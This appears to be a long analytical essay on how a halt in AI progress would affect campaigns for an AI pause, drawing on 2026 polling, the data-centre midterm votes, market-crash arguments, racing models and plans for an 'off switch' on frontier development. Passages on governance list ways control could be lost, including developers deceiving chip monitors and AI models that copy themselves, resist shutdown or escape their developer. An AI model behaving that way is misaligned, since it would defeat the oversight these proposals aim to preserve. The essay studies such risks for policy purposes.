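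A crash would shrink the industry's lobbying budgets too, and it isn't obvious which side would suffer more. According to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), a campaign group estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 before the November 2026 local votes on data centres, yet the industry lost almost everywhere. A popular cause can survive on a small budget, but technical work, such as finding ways to verify an international pause, depends on paid specialists and would be more vulnerable to funding cuts.

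### Which effects need a real stop

People who make this argument often cite lower perceived danger, lost credibility and lost resources together, but these have different triggers, and each can begin without a complete stop.

People judge AI's danger by what they notice, so an apparent plateau is enough to lower their fear. Sceptics declared a ceiling after GPT-5 while frontier models were still improving. A real stop might go unnoticed for some time if companies kept launching impressive products built on unchanged models. But if a plateau was only apparent, a striking new model could quickly bring the fear back, so only a real stop could be relied on to keep it low for years.

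Advocates lose credibility when they predict something by a certain date and it doesn't happen, which a slowdown can cause as easily as a stop. Someone who predicted a dangerous system by 2028 would be wrong even if it arrived in 2031. Advocates who gave no dates, or who mostly warned about existing harms, would lose much less credibility. After a slowdown, a later breakthrough might restore some trust in the forecasters, but a lasting stop would rule that out.

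Safety funding depends on the price of donors' assets, so higher interest rates or a recession could cut it without any change in AI. A real stop might leave funding intact if companies kept earning good profits from existing models and investors had not counted on better ones.

### Whether support depends on forecasts

Leicht's 2024 argument is based on the assumption that people support restraint because they expect AI to become more capable. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that calls for regulation will become more frequent and more demanding as AI improves. Even if this is right, the calls would not necessarily fade once AI stopped improving, because the campaign groups and grievances that had formed by then would still exist.

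Political interest in safety can also fall while AI is improving. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that a statement on AI by the Group of Seven (G7) leading economies omitted the word "safety". Kraus saw the omission as part of a broader shift in international discussions, and it happened during a year of steady progress in frontier AI.

Leicht has since qualified his premise. In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), he argued that AI's unpopularity may be only weakly related to its actual risks. He thought its unpopularity would depend more on whether politicians could connect AI to existing grievances about the economy or big technology companies, and on how strongly people felt those grievances. If so, a stop would do little to calm voters during a recession, since they could blame AI for unemployment whatever the real cause.

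Leicht also noted that many of AI's critics regard it as a scam and accuse technology elites of damaging the environment for nothing. A stop would seem to prove those critics right. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* makes the related argument, from the critics' side, that eliminating all the hype would solve hardly any of AI's problems. One of its examples is manipulative political text and images, which existing models can produce automatically.

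Polling from autumn 2026 partly supports this reply to Leicht's earlier argument. In the survey reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, which depends more clearly on more capable AI than the other dangers listed.

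Other results fit Leicht's original premise better. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of American adults held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. A stop would remove much of the reason for complaints about speed, although some respondents may have meant how quickly AI was spreading through daily life. About eight in ten also wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, and the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes loss of control as an increasingly pressing concern.

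Even people's fear for their jobs is partly about what AI might do later. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the poll's reporters that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down a motorway around the clock. He still had his job, so a stop might reassure him. All these polls were taken during rapid progress, and people might answer differently after a stop.

### From data centres to a pause on development

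Opposition to data centres depends much less on forecasts. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres in November 2026 and sided against the industry on all but one. Counts differ between trackers, and *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, lists 47 measures, on which 77% of about 266,000 votes favoured restrictions. It also cites a March Gallup poll in which 72% of respondents gave environmental or quality-of-life reasons for concern.

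The complaints are about present costs. An organiser in northern Florida told Mother Jones that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on doors. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the winning Senate candidate in Texas had called for an end to a sales tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Such complaints could continue after AI progress stopped, as long as companies kept building data centres to run existing models. But if a crash ended construction, much of the opposition would no longer have anything to campaign against.

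A limit on data centres is also much weaker than a pause on development. Some of the local measures ban construction, while others only cap energy use or advise officials to act. The Free Press Journal reports that analysts expected tighter rules rather than broad bans, and that projects might move to other states. A national moratorium on construction would go further, but companies could still train models in existing data centres.

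Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for such a moratorium in March 2026, and moderate Democrats rejected it within hours. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argued that the moratorium's supporters had too little in common to produce a good pause. They included people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, all of whom have larger constituencies than people worried about catastrophic risks. He expected supporters to bargain away the terms that matter most for safety, such as limits on what companies develop internally. The midterms strengthened the moratorium's supporters. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had campaigned for a federal moratorium, though that is still less than a tenth of the 535 members of Congress.

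*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that a movement against AI is growing regardless of what Leicht wants, so people worried about extinction should join it and try to steer it. Some of them would welcome the delay from a data-centre moratorium even without the other parts of a pause. Leicht answered in the comments that they would have too little influence to secure the most demanding parts, above all an international agreement. After a stop they would probably have even less influence, because they mainly worry about more capable models, which a stop would rule out, while higher electricity bills would remain.

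Public support for a complete halt is weak even during rapid progress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Job losses might not change this much. The research paper *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation in several countries. The messages changed people's policy preferences but made them less likely to take political action, and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. Someone who loses a job to an existing system gains nothing directly from a ban on building a better one. Unemployment benefits, retraining or limits on how employers use AI would help more.

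## The view that a stop would make restrictions easier to pass

Some people expect a stop to make AI restrictions easier to pass, for two reasons. It could scare off investors, leaving AI companies with less money and influence to resist new laws. It could also lead countries and companies to expect little from further development, so they would give up little by agreeing to halt it.

### Restricting a weakened industry

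On 11 October 2024, Remmelt Ellen argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the period after an AI market crash would be the best opportunity to restrict the industry. He expected AI executives to be distracted and to lose political influence as funding dried up and the media turned against them. For a short time, he argued, campaigners could get governments to enforce existing laws and pass new ones. The measures he listed included limits on compute, rules against scraping (the automated collection of data from websites), protections for workers, and product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

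Remmelt thought these measures would together make it hard to develop general-purpose models commercially, though none of them is a pause. A limit on compute would restrain development more than liability would, because it applies directly to training. Liability matters mainly once a company sells a product, so a developer could keep building more capable models for its own use.

Remmelt hoped to unite people who already have complaints about AI, among them environmentalists, artists, exploited workers and experts on deepfakes. Their complaints don't depend on AI becoming more capable, so a stop would not discredit them in the way Leicht feared it would discredit advocates who predict disaster. Remmelt conceded that rules aimed at artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would be harder to pass, because the public would doubt that anyone could build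 it.

Remmelt went further in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, published on the forum LessWrong in April 2025. He expected people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash, and he thought AI safety groups were badly placed to lead a campaign. In his view, they were already losing the influence they had sought inside companies and governments, had few people who could build agreement between groups that often oppose each other, and had no training in confrontational tactics such as civil disobedience. He therefore wanted donors to fund a movement outside AI safety. The post is one of three in his series *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (2025), which ends with advice on funding such a movement.

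Many advocates of regulation expect a warning shot, a near-catastrophic accident, to persuade governments. Remmelt preferred a crash, because an accident serious enough to persuade them would mean that AI was already dangerous, and companies with such capable systems could probably still find backers for supposedly safer versions. After a crash, governments could act before many people were at risk.

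This argument concerns a crash, so it applies to a stop only if the stop causes one. One commenter on the April post said this could happen through a cycle in which models improve less, investors withdraw, companies cut their research and models improve even less. But if companies kept earning good profits from existing models after a stop, they could resist new laws as easily as before.

Other commenters doubted that even a crash would weaken developers for long. Companies can cut spending on training quickly, while their existing data centres would remain and make compute cheap. Remmelt accepted this, and worried that researchers would use the cheap compute to look for more efficient model designs. Microsoft might also take over a failing OpenAI, which would then have the lobbying resources of one of the world's largest companies.

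In comments on *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Remmelt at first put the chance of a crash within five years at 80% or more, but by February 2025 he had lowered it to 40%, partly because of the incoming US administration's ties to technology investors. Those ties also weaken his political argument, since a government close to investors might protect AI companies after a crash.

In May 2025 Remmelt bet that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, at odds of $5,000 to $25,000. He planned to give any winnings to someone who would organise communities against the weakened companies. According to *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), he wins only if at least two of three revenue figures fall very low. OpenAI's annual revenue, for example, would have to drop below $1.6 billion. Remmelt thought investment might collapse while customers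 kept paying for subscriptions. Developers would then have less money for large training runs but still enough to fight new laws.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

AI share prices fell sharply in late 2026 while frontier models were still improving. The fall gives some evidence about how a weaker industry affects politics, but not about how a stop would affect it. Bertoldi and Buti, in *The AI Sell-Off Gives EU Leverage Over Big Tech*, report that companies in the Nasdaq index lost $8.7 trillion in market value from the index's peak on 6 October to 20 November.

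Much of the political hostility came before the fall in prices. The Nasdaq dropped more than 5% on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Nam, in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout*, attributes this to fear that a Democratic Congress would crack down on AI. No new restrictions had caused the sell-off, as IBTimes UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion Over Fears of Democrats' Promise* (2026) points out. Voters had turned against data centres while the industry was still rich, the reverse of the order Remmelt expected. Martin, in *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, also lists heavy debt, doubtful revenue and AI companies' investments in one another as causes.

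Bertoldi and Buti argue that the sell-off has strengthened the European Union. American companies now need a return on what they have spent, so they need European customers more than Europe needs their products. The EU can therefore resist pressure to loosen its rules. This is a more modest claim than Remmelt's, because keeping a law is usually easier than passing one. Bertoldi and Buti also warn that European share prices tend to fall with American ones, and that a slump in Europe could make deregulation more tempting.

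Several US proposals resemble Remmelt's list. Business Today's *Tough regulations ahead?* describes plans for clearer liability, independent safety tests and protection from higher electricity bills, but says President Trump will probably resist them. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), members of Congress had not agreed on the core of a law by early December. That week a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. It is too early to say whether the industry's losses will help any of these efforts.

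Two bills allow a rough check of Remmelt's concession about general AI. The data-centre moratorium introduced by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez appeals to many of the groups he had in mind. It would last until Congress required government review of AI products, protected workers and gave communities a say over new sites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The second bill would permanently ban superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically important field. It would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department issued safety rules. Heffernan (2026), in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a hostile opinion piece, counts 20 House co-sponsors for the moratorium and 12 for the superintelligence bill. The gap fits Remmelt's concession, but the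 second bill is three months newer and has had less time to attract support.

The coalition also has a weakness that a crash could make worse. Semafor's *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC* reports that an electrical workers' union opposes bans on data centres because they eliminate well-paid construction jobs. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium. Straight Arrow's *Data centers are a thorny issue for Democrats. Maine shows us why* says she mentioned a project in Jay, a small town that had lost more than 100 jobs when its mill closed. In a recession, more towns would lose jobs as Jay did. Many Americans also own AI shares through their pensions, and after heavy losses they might want the government to help the industry recover.

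### When rivals have less to gain

A common objection to a pause is that a country that paused alone might let a rival gain a decisive lead. A complete stop in AI progress would weaken this objection by making the lead less valuable. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand. This takes no treaty, because almost nobody would gain by eating it. Bans on technologies of little use are easier to agree on for the same reason, and talk of an arms race fades in "The Plateau" for similar reasons.

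Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make a related argument using game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Their preprint, which has not been through peer review, does not discuss a stop. In it, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × (1 − P) − 1

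Here C is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, relative to the value of winning safely. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing the race safely is as good as winning it) to 1 (winner takes all). P is the state's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy, and s is the chance that a state which wins by racing avoids catastrophe (85% in the preprint). A higher σ makes it harder to predict the winner from who is ahead.

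For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with σ at 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6, meaning that losing control must be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If W falls to 0.7, the threshold drops to about 0.8.

A stop could lower W, because a slightly better model would give its owner only a small advantage. That could raise C even if no one became more afraid, since C doubles when the value of winning halves and the feared harm stays the same. In the winner-takes-all example, a state with a C of 1 would race, but with a C of 2 it would keep to a joint pause. It would still need to trust its rival, because it would pause alone only if C were above about 8.9. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, presents the same argument without the mathematics and includes the caveat that problems of trust and verification could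 prevent an agreement.

Roussel and colleagues' equations don't support their further claim that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible favours a pause. One of the two states always wins in the model, so σ covers doubt about which state will win but not the possibility that neither can. Suppose there were only a one-in-ten chance that anyone could build superintelligence, and that racing and pausing worked out equally well if nobody could. The expected gains and dangers of racing would both be a tenth as large, and the threshold would not change. Doubt about feasibility would change the decision only if it reduced the expected gains and dangers by different amounts, or if the pause itself had a downside.

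### A small model of a joint pause

A simpler model can include both possibilities. Suppose a state backs a joint pause when

pH − G − c > 0

where p is the chance it gives to further development causing a disaster, H is the harm from that disaster, G is the gain it would forgo by pausing, and c is the cost of negotiating the pause and checking that others comply. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument and don't estimate any real quantity. H is 500 throughout, and p is 10% in the first case, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the third.

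| What the state believes | pH | G | c | pH − G − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is improving fast and rivals are racing | 50 | 60 | 5 | −15 |
| AI has probably stopped, but a breakthrough is possible | 20 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| AI has stopped permanently | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | −4.5 |

While AI is improving fast, the state fears a disaster but expects the gain from winning to outweigh the harm, so it races. Once progress seems to have stopped, it expects to gain little from the next model but still worries that someone will find a dangerous new method, so a joint pause becomes worthwhile. If it comes to believe that the stop is permanent, the harm it fears is still twice the gain it expects, but both are too small to justify paying for negotiators and inspectors. A stop can therefore favour a pause while the state is still unsure that the stop will last.

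The result depends on hopes falling faster than fears. If both halved from their level during the race, the total would be 25 − 30 − 5 = −10, and the state would keep racing. Hopes might fall faster because businesses and armed forces can plan around steady improvement but not around an unlikely breakthrough, which could still frighten a government. The UK Government, for example, has warned about surprise after a period of slow progress. Leicht's argument about complacency and some of the evidence in the preprint count against this. Roussel and colleagues link growing concern about superintelligence since 2023 partly to new capabilities and unpredictable behaviour, both of which might become rarer after a stop.

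Even if hopes did fall faster at first, the opportunity might be brief. Suppose people then lost their remaining belief in a breakthrough, and hopes and fears shrank by the same proportion from their levels in the second case. Once both had fallen below about 31% of those levels, the difference between them would have dropped from 16 to less than the cost of 5, and the pause would no longer be worthwhile. Checking could also become more expensive, because gains in efficiency would give inspectors more developers to watch. If c rose above 16, a joint pause would not be worthwhile even in the second case.

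The model also treats a state as a single decision-maker. In practice, most of the gains given up in a pause would have gone to AI companies and their investors, who might oppose it even if the country as a whole had little to lose. A crash could make their opposition easier to overcome, but it could also make a government desperate for growth and unwilling to give up even a small chance of better AI.

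## The view that a pause would no longer matter

If AI progress had stopped for good, a pause would ban something nobody could do anyway. People who hold this view can still want strict rules on the use of existing systems. Hospitals would still have to decide how far to trust an AI diagnosis, and employers which work to automate.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an influential essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on how AI is used. They hold this view even though they expect capabilities to keep increasing rather than stop.

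### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades, and stayed under human control. They divide its progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, that make AI more capable. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion happens as those decisions add up, sometimes only after laws, habits and workplaces have changed. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden gain in capability doesn't bring an equally sudden change in the economy.

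Safety is one limit on how quickly AI is adopted. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do only after suspecting an infection. Errors like this are hard to catch in advance, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

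Organisations also change slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, retrained their workers and gave them more autonomy. Much of what a firm knows is unwritten, so developers may have to adapt AI to each industry, or even each company.

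Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of invention matters little, because both the benefits and the harms of AI come mainly from deployment. They repeated this view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), after GPT-5 had disappointed many users and interest in their essay had surged. They found the surge strange, since they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. Newport came closer to that prediction in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, which suggested in August 2025 that AI might not get much better for a while. Frontier models have improved greatly since then, which counts against Newport's suggestion but not against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

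The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, rejects the argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The first claim it disputes is that advanced AI will diffuse slowly once it exists. A stop at today's level would make this dispute less important, because the advanced systems it concerns would never arrive.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience and to reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They argue that a model often has no way to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since a marketing department and a fraudster could ask for the same persuasive email. They would therefore put the main defences in email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

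Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology. Thompson accepted their account of slow economic change but thought the risks might justify extraordinary restrictions on AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more extraordinary the more it rests on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A pause passed by a legislature would go through normal lawmaking, but it would still rest on anticipated harms, which would look less likely after a stop.

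Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions would work. Controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously costly, but they have been at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the best closed models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. They warn that a single breakthrough that made training cheap could undo a system built on restriction. After a stop, steady efficiency gains could have the same effect more slowly, just as they would erode a compute threshold.

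Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of the measures they favour, such as encouraging open-weight models to increase competition, could make a future superintelligence harder to control. They therefore advise governments to pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course. A permanent stop would also remove that reason for caution, because superintelligence would no longer be possible. People could still misuse open models, however, and nobody could recall the copies already released.

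People who worry about more advanced AI can support resilience too. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) wants resilience at the core of national AI strategy and includes superintelligence among the systems a country might face. The normal-technology view also does not rule out new laws. According to the legal review site Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

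### How many jobs a stalled AI could take

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that if AI progress totally stalled that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away (Patel, 2025). He also rejected the claim that even then, the AI of 2025 would change the economy far more than the internet had.

His main reason was that language models don't learn on the job. A human editor learns what an audience likes and improves over months, whereas a model loses what it has picked up when the session ends. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and rated them five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He thought more data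 would not fix this, so he still hired people.

Patel was answering Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, two Anthropic researchers he had interviewed on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Bricken had said that even if AI progress totally stalled, people should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years, because the work was so valuable and data on it was easy enough to collect. He thought automation would pay even if developers had to teach a model each task separately. Douglas agreed that existing algorithms were sufficient, given enough of the right data.

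The two sides described slightly different stalls. Douglas meant a stall in algorithms, during which companies would keep collecting data and training models on it. A model trained on millions of hours of office work would probably be more capable than any existing one, but a complete stop would rule out training one. Patel's estimate is therefore closer to the scenario considered here, although he also expected extra data to make little difference. Bricken's estimate also concerned tasks, whereas Patel's concerned employment, and an accountant who hands half her tasks to AI may keep her job.

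Neither estimate applies directly to a stop now, because the models have improved greatly since. The best models' time horizon on METR's software tests has grown several times over, so if progress stopped now, existing models could automate much more work than Patel had in mind, at least in software.

His objection may still hold for other work, since a model can finish long tasks without learning from them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel observed that developers were training models in advance to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He took this as a sign that they were not close to building a system that learns as people do. Rob Wiblin, another podcaster, reviewed the evidence again in 2026 and concluded that models still struggled with complex tasks in the real world. He considers how well AI handles messy work to be one of the biggest open questions in forecasting.

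### How much diffusion is left

Most American firms have yet to adopt AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used it in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of firms between 17% and 20% from December to early May. A chart in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that in August the share ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

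Earlier Census figures are lower partly because, until November 2025, the survey question covered only AI used in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

AI use is more common among workers than among firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals in another survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. Much of the gap between this and the 18% figure for firms arises because small firms are numerous but employ few people. Some workers may also use AI without their firm counting it.

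The firms in the Census working paper expected adoption to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. Such expectations have been fairly accurate before. The Federal Reserve notes that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June matched this. The expected rise can be roughly projected forward, either at a steady eight percentage points a year or along an S-curve, the usual pattern for new technologies. On an S-curve, the ratio of users to non-users, p/(1 − p), grows by a constant factor, here about 1.28 every six months.

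| Share of firms using AI | Years after reaching 22%, steady growth | Years after reaching 22%, S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 6.9 |

If the 22% figure is for mid-2026, the share of firms using AI would reach 70% between late 2030 and mid-2032. That would be fast by historical standards. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, electricity took about four decades to go from none to 70% of American households, and telephones took about six, though newer technologies have spread faster. The projection assumes that nothing slows adoption later, but a stop could do so if firms lost interest or a crash left them short of money.

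These figures are also a poor measure of how much a firm uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The reorganisation that made electricity profitable for factories came long after the first electric motors. Regulators could therefore face new uses of AI throughout the 2030s, even if no model had improved since 2026.

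### Risks from the models that already exist

Slow diffusion gives governments time to deal with lost jobs or faulty medical tools, but much less protection against criminals. As Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2026 essay, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. One person with a capable model can do damage while institutions such as hospitals are still deciding how to use AI.

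Existing models already make cyberattacks cheaper. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) explains that the need for skilled labour used to limit attackers to tailored attacks on a few valuable targets or crude attacks on many. AI agents can tailor attacks to thousands of small targets, and most attempts can fail as long as each one costs little. To use invented figures, if an attempt costs $5 and a success earns $1,000, attacks are profitable when more than one in 200 succeeds. If running the same model became ten times cheaper and the cost of an attempt fell to 50 cents, the threshold would drop to one in 2,000. A stop in AI progress would limit how good the model could get, but criminals would still benefit from falling prices.

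Copies would spread as well. If open-weight developers stayed only months behind, they would match the best closed models within months of a stop. Zhuo and colleagues point out that a company can monitor customers who use a model through its servers, but not people who run it themselves. Attackers can also remove a model's safeguards with cheap further training. The danger from a given model could therefore grow for some years after AI stops improving.

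Supporters of resilience can reply that defenders gain from a stop too. While models keep improving, a software company that has fixed every flaw the best model can find has to search again when a better one appears. After a stop, its repairs would last. Narayanan and Kapoor give fuzzers as a historical example. These programs feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. They have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

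This reply is convincing for large software companies, which can test their products before criminals see them. It is weaker for the schools, hospitals and power grids that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as poorly defended, some of which lack the staff to install fixes. They also recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites before defences caught up. Zhuo and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders. They want defenders to build attacking agents inside closed test environments, then use the findings to train agents that only defend.

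Defense is harder still in biology, because finding a weakness in the human body doesn't provide a way to repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead make it harder to turn information into a weapon, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help against any attacker, whether or not they use AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor call governments' record on resilience underwhelming, and the complacency Leicht feared during a plateau could make it worse.

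A pause would do nothing about these dangers, since they come from existing models. Limits on releasing model weights would address them more directly. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose lasting limits but accept that briefly restricting access might help defenders prepare. A short delay could be more useful after a stop than before one. Defenders could spend a few months preparing for the most capable model they would ever face, whereas during rapid progress they would soon have to prepare for the next one.

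## The view that a stop is time to build the means for a later pause

Nobody could be sure during a stop that it was permanent, though a later pause might be pointless if it was. Leicht expects that cheaper computing and better algorithms would eventually make AI development attractive again, whether a plateau had technical or economic causes. On this view, a stop is an interval of unknown length, and governments should use it to build the means to halt development later. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, calls this "building the brakes". Governments would need records of where AI chips are, ways to check what the chips are doing, and agreements with rival states. Building these means would not commit a government to a pause.

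The most detailed plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers think AI is on course to cause human extinction. The researchers have fast progress in mind, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a stop.

### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they agreed that they should. He starts by imagining that states ban training above a certain amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade. Under these controls, people can keep using existing models.

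The controls apply mainly to training because training a model is much easier to police than running one. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual AI chips) to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models fill about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no state can yet prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model, meaning one that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help in building another model that could, or be modified to do either.

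Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose this ability, in four groups:

- **Hardware.** Chips may spread too widely for anyone to find them, chip factories may multiply, or developers may learn to deceive the monitors.
- **Compute limits.** Better algorithms may make a small, unmonitored cluster sufficient, or developers may learn to split one training run among many such clusters.
- **Dangerous models.** Somebody may train one, release it, or release one that can copy itself and resist being shut down.
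- **Politics.** Society may come to depend on AI, companies may gain influence, or the United States and China may go to war.

He rates four of the 15 as reversible, six as difficult and five as almost impossible to reverse. Those five are continued algorithmic progress, new methods that need far less compute, and the three in the "dangerous models" group. He warns that governments may not notice a point of no return until they have passed it, since nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so he advises them to act early.

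Barnett's recommendations are modest compared with the controls they prepare for. He says governments should locate existing stockpiles of chips, require new chips to report their location in order to work, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. They should also keep chipmaking equipment in few countries and fund research into devices that can distinguish training from ordinary use. Developers should have to report capabilities and incidents, perhaps to inspectors stationed at the company. The United States and China should begin sharing information about their data centres and models. Barnett thinks all this would cost relatively little today.

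### The off switch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes an "Off Switch" that such measures could lead to. This is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let a legitimate authority, such as a coalition of states, stop dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. Barnett and Scher call such a stop a "Halt" and would like one eventually, but for now they mainly ask governments to preserve the option. They think officials who doubt the extinction risk could still support this, because the same machinery would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

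They divide a Halt into three stages. Governments first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. A short-term pause of months or years then gives them time to prepare the third stage, a long-term moratorium, because the means for it would not be ready at once. The United States might pause alone at first and use its lead over China to negotiate. That lead may be short. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause.

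A complete stop would provide the same preparation time without requiring any country to give up a lead, but nobody would control when it ended. A breakthrough could end it at any time, whereas a government that pauses development can wait until its inspectors are ready before resuming.

Inspection matters because a state may hold back only if it trusts its rival to do the same, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. In Carlsmith's example, which uses invented numbers, racing to superintelligence lowers the risk of extinction from 60% to 50% if the rival is also racing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival is holding back.

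Scher and colleagues' draft agreement shows how much inspection a long moratorium might need. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, far below today's frontier, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues propose introducing these rules in stages and accept that the agreement would sacrifice some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Carlsmith worries more about the concentration of power but still supports building the means to pause.

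### What a stop would close off

Barnett does not discuss a stop, but his list can be used as a checklist for one. The last column below is a judgement about how a stop would affect the main items.

| Way of losing the option | Barnett's rating | During a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Someone trains or releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible to reverse | Mostly closed, unless an existing model already qualifies |
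| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible to reverse | Open, except on the strict reading of a stop |
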